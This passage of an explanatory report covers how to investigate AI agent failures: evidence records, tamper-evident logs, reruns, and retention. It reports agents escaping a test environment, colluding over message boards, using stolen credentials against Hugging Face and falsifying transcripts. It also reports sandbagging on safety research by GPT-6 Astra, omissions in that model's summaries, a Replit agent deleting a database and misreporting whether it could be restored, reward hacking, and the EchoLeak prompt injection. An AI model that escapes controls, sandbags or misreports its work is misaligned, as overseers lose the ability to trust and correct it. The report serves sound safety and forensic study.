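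Most of the evidence against OpenAI's training comes from OpenAI's own report. The company searched past training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had both increased during the runs that contributed to Internal Model 1. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same in the run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

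Some of this behaviour earned rewards. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also trained some models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to unofficial channels. Internal Model 1 trained while agents had both the message board and unintended internet access.

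This makes it hard to accept that the agents' behavior was "rare and unexpected." OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. The agents had also done much of this before. OpenAI erased the first message board on July 6 when it rebuilt the software service, and by July 8 agents had created another. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

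These repetitions do not prove that training was the main cause, because the agents had access to a similar, poorly secured service each time. The same model in a properly sealed environment would not have harmed Hugging Face. People outside OpenAI also cannot tell whether Internal Model 1 was more prone to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the attacking agents ran on Internal Model 1, but OpenAI did not publish how many agents were running on each model in total.

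Training influences how often agents try to get out, and security influences how often they succeed. A company that relies on security alone has to improve it as fast as its agents get better at breaking it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

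OpenAI's plan addresses both its security and its models' behaviour, so the company did not blame security alone. It promises tighter isolation, checks for misbehaviour throughout training, and thresholds for stepping in. It also intends to reward models that stop safely when a task is impossible, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", a series of ordinary faults that it can fix one at a time. He agrees that the fixes are necessary but doubts they are sufficient, because he thinks they mainly treat symptoms. OpenAI concedes that future incidents may look different and says it is also working on more general techniques. The two August reports cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how the next models behave in situations that OpenAI did not train for.

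OpenAI could test how much the training contributed by training two copies of a model, one with the rewarded cheating and one without, and counting how often each tried to escape the same environment. Wijk and colleagues could not even run Internal Model 1, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

### What could an air-accident investigator have done?

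On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described the access it wanted. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The investigators would ask what happened, what in the training or circumstances caused it, and whether the company's planned fixes would address those causes.

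METR had already studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or hiding what they had done. The list makes it harder to treat the Hugging Face incident as a freak event. It can't show how common such behaviour is, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and recorded. METR would also need to know how many times agents ran without trouble.

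Some critics want investigators with legal powers like those of the NTSB, the US agency that examined the Tempe crash. The NTSB mainly investigates air accidents, and US law gives it far more control in those investigations than OpenAI gave the researchers.

| | METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation | The NTSB in an air accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Both the misbehaviour and its root causes | Seven agreed questions, within dates that OpenAI set | The NTSB decides |
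| Physical or technical tests | Run every model involved and, ideally, retrain without parts of the data | Use GPT-5.6 Sol but not Internal Model 1 | Examine and test the aircraft and its parts |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments, and searches of the training data | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board, but no training data | Take the flight recorders and subpoena documents |
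| People | Interview employees | Speak with nine researchers | Subpoena witnesses |

The NTSB also writes its own reports. An aircraft manufacturer can submit its view of the cause but cannot remove passages it dislikes. The NTSB does not need an invitation to investigate, so its investigators have less reason to worry that a harsh report will lose them access to the next accident.

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

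Investigators with legal powers would still depend on the company's knowledge. Even the NTSB relied on Uber and Volvo to simulate the Tempe crash. Someone investigating an AI failure would similarly need the developer's engineers to explain how they trained the model and where they kept the records. Compulsion could also make employees more cautious about what they say, especially if they expect lawsuits. Aviation rules require safety investigations to be separate from proceedings over blame in order to limit this problem.

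Speed is the main advantage of voluntary access. Wijk and colleagues published just over five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, whereas the NTSB took about 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. An AI company may replace a model several times in that period. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could first establish the basic facts. The August report could serve as that first stage. A second investigation, with power to question employees, could begin by asking the staff on call on June 27 why they let the run continue.

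## Which records are needed to reconstruct an AI failure?

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident needed three visits to OpenAI to get a reasonably complete set of transcripts. Other investigators may recover less, because some of the most useful evidence about an AI failure disappears almost immediately unless someone has arranged in advance to save it.

Ezell and colleagues choose what to save based on their three groups of causes: system factors in how the agent was built, contextual factors in a particular task, and cognitive errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The system factors include the scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input and passes its commands to tools.

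A coding assistant adding payments through the company Stripe to a website could make several kinds of cognitive error. It might overlook existing payment code, fail to understand that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly, decide to build its own card form when Stripe's is safer, or leave out the code that handles errors. These categories describe the agent's behaviour without implying that it thinks like a person. An investigator who finds a cognitive error still has to look for the system and contextual factors behind it.

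Public information explains only part of the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send confidential data to an attacker without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the email or block the outgoing data, and that Copilot could read an inbox to which anyone could send mail. But they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as someone else's and followed them anyway. Clearer labels on text from outsiders might fix the first problem but would do little for the second. An investigator would need the email, Copilot's full input and its reasoning trace to find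 out which happened, and would also need the change log for Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

### What to save and what to report

An agent can contain several models and a lot of ordinary code, so Ezell and colleagues want its activity log to record the inputs and outputs of every component. Much of this is private, so they separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep and show to investigators on request.

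| Record | Question it helps answer | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request and outside information | What was the agent asked to do, and what did it read? | Extracts without personal data | Complete text |
| System prompt | What were its standing instructions? | Parts that are not sensitive | Complete text as it stood at the time |
| Scaffolding logs | Did the surrounding code pass everything on correctly? | Parts that are not sensitive | Inputs and outputs of each component, with timestamps |
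| Reasoning trace | How did the agent interpret the task and choose what to do? | Redacted extracts | Complete trace |
| Model version and settings | Which system was running? | Exact version, and settings such as the random seed | Access to the same version |
| Documentation and change log | How was the system built, and what had changed recently? | Links to public documents | Training details, test results and every change to the model or scaffolding |
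| Tool records | What could the agent do, and what did it do? | Each tool's name, version, functions and instructions | Commands, replies, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

A tool's state is the data the tool held at the time, such as the contents of a shopping cart. It is easy to forget because it often isn't in the agent's own log. Reasoning traces may not show how the model actually produced its answer, but they can still suggest what to test.

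Real agents do not save all of this. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can send emails, control a browser and run commands. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it tasks, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. OpenClaw saved conversations, commands and their results in detail. It did not save the exact text it assembled for the model at each step, and it deleted its runtime logs after 24 hours. It saved only as much of the model's reasoning as the provider sent, which for Claude and Gemini was a summary.

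### From a wrong payment to its causes

Suppose a building firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent sends a fraudster £18,200 meant for a timber merchant. The payment tool should have stopped this, because it rejects any account number that differs from the one in the firm's supplier register.

The investigator starts with the last entry in the activity log and works backwards. At 14:32 the agent ordered a payment to an account ending in 4471. At 14:31 it had changed the merchant's account number in the register from one ending in 2203 to the one ending in 4471. When the payment tool checked the payment against the register, it therefore compared the false number with itself and found a match. At 14:30 the agent had opened an email, apparently from the merchant, that announced new bank details. In its reasoning trace, the agent wrote that the email was newer than the register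 and that it had been instructed to use the most recent details.

The system prompt did contain that instruction. According to the change log, an employee had added it nine days earlier, after several payments to closed accounts had failed. The instruction replaced a line that told the agent to stop and ask a person whenever account numbers differed. The same change let the agent edit the register. The model had not changed for two months.

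The scaffolding logs also show that the scaffolding passed the model only the name and account number from the merchant's entry in the register, leaving out a note to confirm any new bank details by phone.

An investigator who looked only at the payment command would have missed all of this. As Shah notes in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. The agent made a cognitive error when it treated an unconfirmed email as better evidence than the register. The fake email was a contextual factor. The new instruction, the permission to edit the register and the missing note were system factors, and the firm can fix all three.

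The log also does little to show whether the agent's action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influenced an agent's action from information that justified it. The email influenced the payment but did not justify it, because nobody had confirmed who sent it. The log would have looked much the same if the email had really come from the merchant.

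### What if one record is missing?

If the firm had failed to save any one of these records, the investigator would have been left with at least two explanations.

| Missing record | Explanations the investigator can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| The email | A fraudster supplied the account number, or the model made it up |
| Tool records | The agent changed the register, or the payment tool's check was broken |
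| Reasoning trace | The agent overlooked the old number, or noticed it and trusted the email more |
| Scaffolding logs | The model ignored the note about phoning, or never received it |
| System prompt | The agent followed its instructions, or misquoted them |
| Change log | The weakness was nine days old, or had been there since launch |
| Model version | The new instruction made the agent easier to fool, or a model update did |

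Most of these pairs require different repairs, and some implicate different companies. Without a record of the model version, for example, the firm could blame the model's developer for a bad update, and the developer could blame the firm for a bad instruction.

Several records are often missing at once because different organisations hold them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that people routinely copy an agent's output into emails, reports and other systems that strip out the information about how the agent produced it.

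*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how an investigator's access affects what they can establish. A financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider has the training data and can link the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has its own prompts, documents and logs, and can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, but it can't look inside the model. A regulator who sees only the agent's outputs can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what it was given to read.

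The regulator also learns that the provider has since updated the model, so the regulator may end up testing a different system from the one that failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped link between each output and the exact model and settings that produced it. They also advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, such as the text assembled for the model, and durable evidence, such as training data, later. They have not tried their method on real investigations, but the case shows that the people who first suffer from a failure often have the least access to the evidence that would explain it.

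### What does a rerun need?

An investigator can use records to form hypotheses about the failure, then test them by rerunning the system. In the payment case, the obvious test is to restore the old instruction, give the agent the same email and see whether it still pays the fraudster.

An investigator needs the same model to rerun a failure. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of every model that is publicly released or in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later reruns possible, but the commitment doesn't include access for outsiders. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI still had records of what Internal Model 1 had done, but the outside researchers couldn't run the model.

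An investigator needs the model's saved weights as well as the scaffolding, settings and tools as they were at the time of the failure. For example, the bugs that made Claude worse in August 2025 were in the software and servers that ran it, so the same weights would have worked normally on repaired servers.

*Diviner* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates faults in large computer networks, recommends replaying a case with the original input, the saved replies from each tool and the versions in use at the time. The building firm has presumably corrected its register since the fraud, so a rerun that consulted the live register would use different facts. If nobody saved the register's original reply, a replay can't recover it. The replay also needs a simulated payment tool, or the firm could pay the fraudster again.

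An agent may behave differently even when it is rerun under the same conditions. Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for the same reminder more than once, and it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular checks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on 500 programming tasks. They tested three models in 12 setups, running each setup ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. One agent solved an estimated 53% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 16% in all five. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick the most probable next token, did not remove the variation. Pairs of attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

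An investigator who reruns a failure also faces a selection problem. They picked that run because it failed, and it may have failed partly through bad luck, so the next attempt will tend to go better even if nobody has fixed anything. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when recorded runs were repeated, failures tended to improve and successes tended to get worse.

Suppose the payment agent falls for the fake email 70% of the time. A single rerun has a 30% chance of going well even if nothing has been fixed, so a firm that changes the instruction and tries once could easily conclude, wrongly, that the problem is solved. Comparing two versions of an agent takes many runs of each. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 combinations of setup and task five times each, and about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts was noise between runs.

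With enough runs, an investigator can also find out where a failure became hard to avoid. Shah's method restarts the agent from each step in turn, many times, and counts how often the failure recurs. Here is how that might look for the payment, with invented results:

| Restart point or change | Payments to the fraudster in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| From opening the email | 70 |
| From the decision to change the register | 72 |
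| From the payment command | 100 |
| From opening the email, with the old instruction restored | 4 |

A restart from an early step also repeats every later decision, so several steps can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a restart still makes a difference, which here is the change to the register. In the last row, which tests the cause more directly, the new instruction raised the failure rate from about 4% to 70%, so it was a major contributing factor. But a 4% chance of paying a fraudster is still too high, so restoring the old instruction would not be enough.

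Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing them separately makes each look fully responsible. Shah tests the steps in many combinations and averages each step's contribution. In a simulated failure with two equally necessary steps, this method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah has tested the method only on simulated failures with known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is uncertain. Asking an AI model instead to read the transcript and name the step at fault was at best about 14% accurate on a 2025 benchmark that Shah cites.

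A company that runs a model on its own servers can make the model's output exactly repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows the model by about 34% on average, which is a serious drawback for a busy service but a minor one for an investigation. Repeating a run exactly helps investigators examine it closely, but they still need varied runs to learn how often the failure happens.

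### Who approved the system, and on what evidence?

The activity log can show that the payment agent was able to edit the register, but not why anyone thought that was safe. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, found the same gap in three incidents in which AI coding agents did serious damage. In one, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. Each destructive action is well documented, but no single record shows which rules permitted it. Solozobov relied on public accounts, so the companies may have records that show this.

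Sidhu and colleagues list organisational records that would help, including the assumptions behind a risk assessment, the safeguards in place, the routes for raising concerns, and dated approvals for each deployment. They also want companies to log every change to an agent's tool access, which would cover the permission to edit the register.

The most useful of these is a decision record, a short note written when someone approves a change. It should state who approved what, which risks they considered, which test results they saw, and who disagreed. Suppose the building firm had written one when it let the agent edit the register. The operations manager approved the change because the agent had processed 200 test invoices without a mistake, but none of them involved new bank details. The bookkeeper objected that fraudsters often send fake bank details, and the manager replied that the payment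 tool would catch them.

This note would change the investigation. The manager had considered fraud and relied on a safeguard, but the change under discussion disabled it by letting the agent edit the list that the payment tool checked. The firm had also received a specific warning, so the fraud was foreseeable and the design was at least partly at fault. The test results looked good only because the test left out the dangerous case.

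Without the note, the investigator would have to rely on memory. Hindsight bias makes this risky even when everyone is honest. The bookkeeper might sincerely remember giving a firmer warning than they gave, and the manager might remember having doubts all along. Each also has a reason to favor the version that makes them look better. A record written before the fraud can be self-serving too, since a manager may write it to justify a choice they have already made, but nobody could have slanted it to fit an outcome they did not yet know.

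Companies should record objections to a launch even if they overrule them and the launch goes well. A company that keeps only the objections that proved right can't work out how often its testers raise false alarms. A reader would need to know that to judge OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers on GPT-4o.

A decision record can be short enough to write under pressure. Two sentences written on June 27, 2026, could have recorded why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. Chat messages sometimes preserve this information by accident, but a deliberate note is easier to find and interpret.

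## How can investigators tell whether records are complete and true?

A saved record can still be wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 (about 7%). In these transcripts, the recorded tool reply was not the real one. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot.

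The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search that found the 96 missed several other cases, including falsifications by the agent that had started the main message board. Careful alterations would also be harder to find than clumsy ones. Wijk and colleagues saw no attempts of intermediate size, which they would have expected to see if there had been ambitious ones. They therefore doubt that they missed anything ambitious, but they could not rule it out.

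### Has anyone changed the log?

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes to it. Most such logs use hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same hash, and a slightly different text gives a completely different one. With a good modern method, nobody can feasibly write a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

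The building firm could have logged its agent's payment to the fraudster this way. Real hashes are often 64 characters long, but these invented ones have four.

| Entry | What the agent did | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:30, opened an email announcing new bank details | None | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 14:31, changed the merchant's account number in the register | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
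| 3 | 14:32, paid £18,200 to the new account | 9c07 | e5b2 |

Suppose the employee who let the agent edit the register wants to hide what followed, and rewrites entry 2 to say the agent only read the register. The hash of entry 2 becomes 41d8, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, 9c07. A program that checks the chain will report the mismatch.

The employee could remove the mismatch by putting 41d8 into entry 3 and recalculating its hash, which might change from e5b2 to 70aa. The log would then be false but consistent, and it would pass the check unless someone outside the employee's control had kept the original final hash. The firm could therefore send its latest hash to an auditor or insurer every few minutes. An auditor could use that one hash to check every entry up to that point, but would learn practically nothing from it about the firm's suppliers or emails.

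A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the software doesn't record changes to the register, the chain runs from the email to the payment without a break. It can also miss deletions at the end of the log. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and only an auditor who already holds e5b2 will know that a later entry existed. Sending a hash on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has happened, makes such deletions harder to hide, because a missing hash shows that the logging stopped or someone interfered with it.

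The falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face incident show another limit. The tool's reply was already false when it reached the transcript, so a hash chain would have preserved the false reply. To catch such an error, an investigator needs a second record from a different system. For example, the building firm's bank has a record of where the £18,200 went that doesn't depend on the agent's log.

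Where a log is kept also affects whether investigators can trust it. Some of OpenAI's agents edited or deleted log files within their own environments, but Wijk and colleagues report that the transcripts came from a separate source that those edits did not affect. They saw no agent succeed in changing a transcript. If OpenAI had relied on the files inside the agents' environments, the agents could have rewritten the main evidence of their own actions.

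The copy of the message board is less certain evidence. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, and has said that by July 19 agents had administrator rights over the machines that hosted the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, because every deletion attempt they saw failed and the agents had little reason to delete messages. A separate system that copied each message as it arrived would have shown whether the board had been altered.

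An outside party that neither the agent nor its operators control should hold that separate copy. Others besides the agent might want to change the log, and a company's own administrators can usually access every server the company runs. If the outside party holds the full log, it can also restore the original, whereas hashes alone would only show that something had changed.

### Is anything missing?

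Most of the transcripts OpenAI supplied lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets had wiped some of the recent history. OpenAI confirmed that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

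They traced messages to transcripts, which covered many of the same events, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The building firm's investigator could similarly pick payments from the bank statement and look for each in the agent's log. If the model provider's invoice lists 40 requests for that afternoon and the log contains 37, the log is missing three. These comparisons can't reveal an event that is missing from both records.

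A missing record is harder to find when the company responsible for the failure says it doesn't exist. This happened in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on the night of April 25, 2019. Dillon Angulo and Naibel Benavides had pulled over to look at the stars (Kushner, 2026, *Paint It Black*). The driver of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, dropped his phone and looked away from the road. The car left the road and hit a stationary SUV, killing Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring Angulo.

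The car recorded the crash in detail. Within about three minutes, it combined its camera video and other data into one file, sent the file to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy, according to a chronology that Electrek (2025) drew from the trial transcript. The police and the plaintiffs both tried to get this data, but Tesla did not produce it. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) refers to reports that the company denied ever having had it.

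The plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, to recover data from the car's Autopilot computer. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, credits a hacker known as greentheonly. The hacker flew to Miami to meet the plaintiffs' legal team and found the missing data within minutes on a copy of the computer's contents. Both accounts can be right if the hacker located the data and Moore analysed it for the court. In July 2025 an accident reconstruction expert told the jury that Tesla had deleted the crash data, as Bolado (2025) reported in *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*.

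The recovered file gave the jury new evidence about the cause of the crash. According to The Spokesman-Review, it showed what the car's cameras had detected beforehand, including Benavides. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) explains that the car had correctly detected that it was heading off the drivable area but did not alert the driver or brake. Without the data, nobody could have told whether the car had failed to detect the danger or had detected it and failed to react. These faults need different repairs, and the second is harder for a manufacturer to excuse. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash.

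Electrek accuses Tesla of deceiving the police and the plaintiffs for years. The deletion of the car's local crash data is weak evidence for this, because PC Gamer reports that Autopilot computers at the time routinely uploaded crash data and then marked the local copy for deletion. The car would have done the same if the data had cleared Tesla. Tesla's denials that it had the data are more troubling, since the car had sent the file to the company's own server. One of Tesla's lawyers told the Washington Post that the company hadn't thought it had the data. A large company can lose track of a file, but Tesla designed the system that sent this one, so it was better placed than anyone to know where to look.

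Investigators should first find out which files the system normally creates and where it sends them. If they only ask for "all the data," they can't tell a lost record from a withheld one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had no direct knowledge of the Benavides case but told Insurance Journal that a Tesla "phones home after the crash" with data such as whether Autopilot was on. An investigator who knows this can ask for the file by name, and for the server's upload log if the company can't find the file. Investigators should also copy a damaged computer's storage before switching the computer on near an internet connection, because it may start uploading and deleting data again.

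Few disputes of this kind become public. Fortune (2025) noted that lawsuits over Tesla crashes usually end in a dismissal or a settlement, and a settlement can leave it unclear what happened to the evidence.

### Can investigators believe what a model writes about itself?

A complete and unaltered reasoning trace can still mislead an investigator. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

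Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning traces would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them, and training rewards both equally if the penalty depends only on the text. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's safety report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, also says that for the same reason the company avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal.

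Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the part of the training software that assigns rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. Investigators who plan to rely on a reasoning trace should therefore ask whether training ever rewarded or penalised the text of such traces, which they can learn only from the developer's training records. The exposure doesn't prove that the models learned to leave things out.

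Agents often reveal what they are doing. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see how often agents would take them. In 681 runs, two AI judges agreed that the agent had gamed the task. In 404 of these (59%), the agent's own text either named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In most of the 404, the agent named the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy, so a reader skimming for signs of guilt might have missed it. In the other 41%, an investigator would have had to find the shortcut in the agent's code or results. Investigators can therefore treat a clear admission as useful evidence, but they can't conclude much from the lack of one.

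A model's explanation after the event is even weaker evidence. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it to change nothing. Lemkin reported on X that the agent then told him he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. He tried it anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

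Lemkin could test that statement in a few minutes. The agent also told him that it had "panicked", which is much harder to test. When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a new text based on the conversation so far. That explanation may sound human and fit the transcript even if it doesn't describe what led to the deletion. An investigator can treat it as a hypothesis to test in reruns, but should first check the database's own log to establish what the agent did.

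### Who reads the logs?

The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were often many millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 150 hours to read three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

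The AI readers made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect other errors remain, and think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The AI readers also tended to favour the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-looking description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI to review the summary, it replied that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. An investigator who used the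 second AI to check the first would have ended up with a less accurate account.

Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues also considered whether it had lied in its analysis. They saw no specific instance of lying, but could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed.

A study OpenAI published in November 2026 gives a concrete example of this worry in a later model, GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, one researcher using Astra to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model.

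To measure how much GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It presented one task in each pair as safety research and the other as research into making models more capable, changing only names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the sessions where staff had first noticed the underperformance, Astra's reasoning showed no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

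IT之家 reports figures showing that an investigator would have learned little by searching Astra's reasoning for admissions. When OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap between the two framings was 5 percentage points. When it also left out the runs in which Astra's reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly, the gap was still 4.7 points. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Such doubts were a warning sign, but a much less explicit one than an admission, and many of the runs that contained them may have had nothing wrong with them.

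OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was sabotaging safety research as a strategy, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Whatever the reason, Astra did not say that it had done less than it was asked to do. In one example, a researcher asked it to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. An AI that did the same with incident logs could give investigators an incomplete analysis that looked finished.

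The study tested coding rather than log reading, so it can't show how often this would happen in an investigation. It is also somewhat reassuring for Wijk and colleagues, because the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between the two framings. But reading transcripts for signs of misbehaviour is a kind of safety research, so investigators should test a model on that task before they trust its results.

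People can check an AI reader's work by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves, but a small sample can miss alterations. If 7% of transcripts have been altered, a random sample of 30 has about an 11% chance (0.93³⁰) of containing none of them. An investigator who read that sample could wrongly conclude that nobody had tampered with the records. It takes a sample of 42 to bring the chance of missing every alteration below 5%, and 64 to bring it below 1%.

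These figures assume that the investigator recognises every alteration. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding no alterations in 30 transcripts rises to about 34%. Reading 30 transcripts at 150 hours each would also take one person more than two years of full-time work. Investigators can read selected passages instead, but they could miss an alteration, which may affect only a few lines out of millions of words.

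A more practical check is to plant alterations in copies of the transcripts and count how many the AI finds. Suppose investigators plant 20 and it finds 15. If it also finds 75% of the real ones, then the 96 altered transcripts it reported imply a true total of about 128. With only 20 planted cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 105 to 190. The estimate also assumes that the planted alterations are as hard to find as the real ones, and investigators can't check this for alterations that nobody has found.

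## How long should logs be kept, and at what cost to privacy?

Suppose the timber merchant gives the building firm 45 days to pay, and complains only when the £18,200 is overdue. If the firm deletes its agent's logs after 30 days, the agent's reasoning trace and commands will be gone by then. The firm can still find out from the bank where the money went, but it can't show why the agent sent it there.

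Failures can take a long time to surface. OpenAI employees first saw an agent using a message board in late May 2026, but the company didn't conclude until July 20 that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. By then, finding out how the boards began required records more than seven weeks old.

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and companies give agents their contracts and source code. The longer a company keeps logs of this material, the longer a thief can steal them, an employee can snoop in them or a court can demand them. Sidhu and colleagues note that collecting less data protects privacy but can leave too little detail to trace a failure, and they list the right balance as an open problem.

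Suppose, for illustration, that half of all failures come to light within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30 days, and so on. A company that keeps logs for 30 days will still have them for 50% of its failures when they come to light. Keeping logs for 90 days raises this to 88%, and for 180 days to 98%. Going from 90 to 180 days doubles the private data in storage but saves the evidence for only about one more failure in ten. A company could choose its retention period more sensibly if it recorded how long each past failure took to come to light.

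### What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep?

In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and those that broke its rules for up to two years. Both figures still appear in Anthropic's policies, which now also include several longer retention periods and one new minimum.

Consumers mostly decide how long companies keep their chats. OpenAI promises in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* to erase a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, and Anthropic makes the same promise in *How long do you store my data?* Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

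Businesses that use a model through an API usually get a shorter default retention period. OpenAI keeps its logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for most inputs and outputs. Google Cloud logs prompts to most of Google's own models only when its safety software flags them as suspicious.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
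|---|---|---|---|
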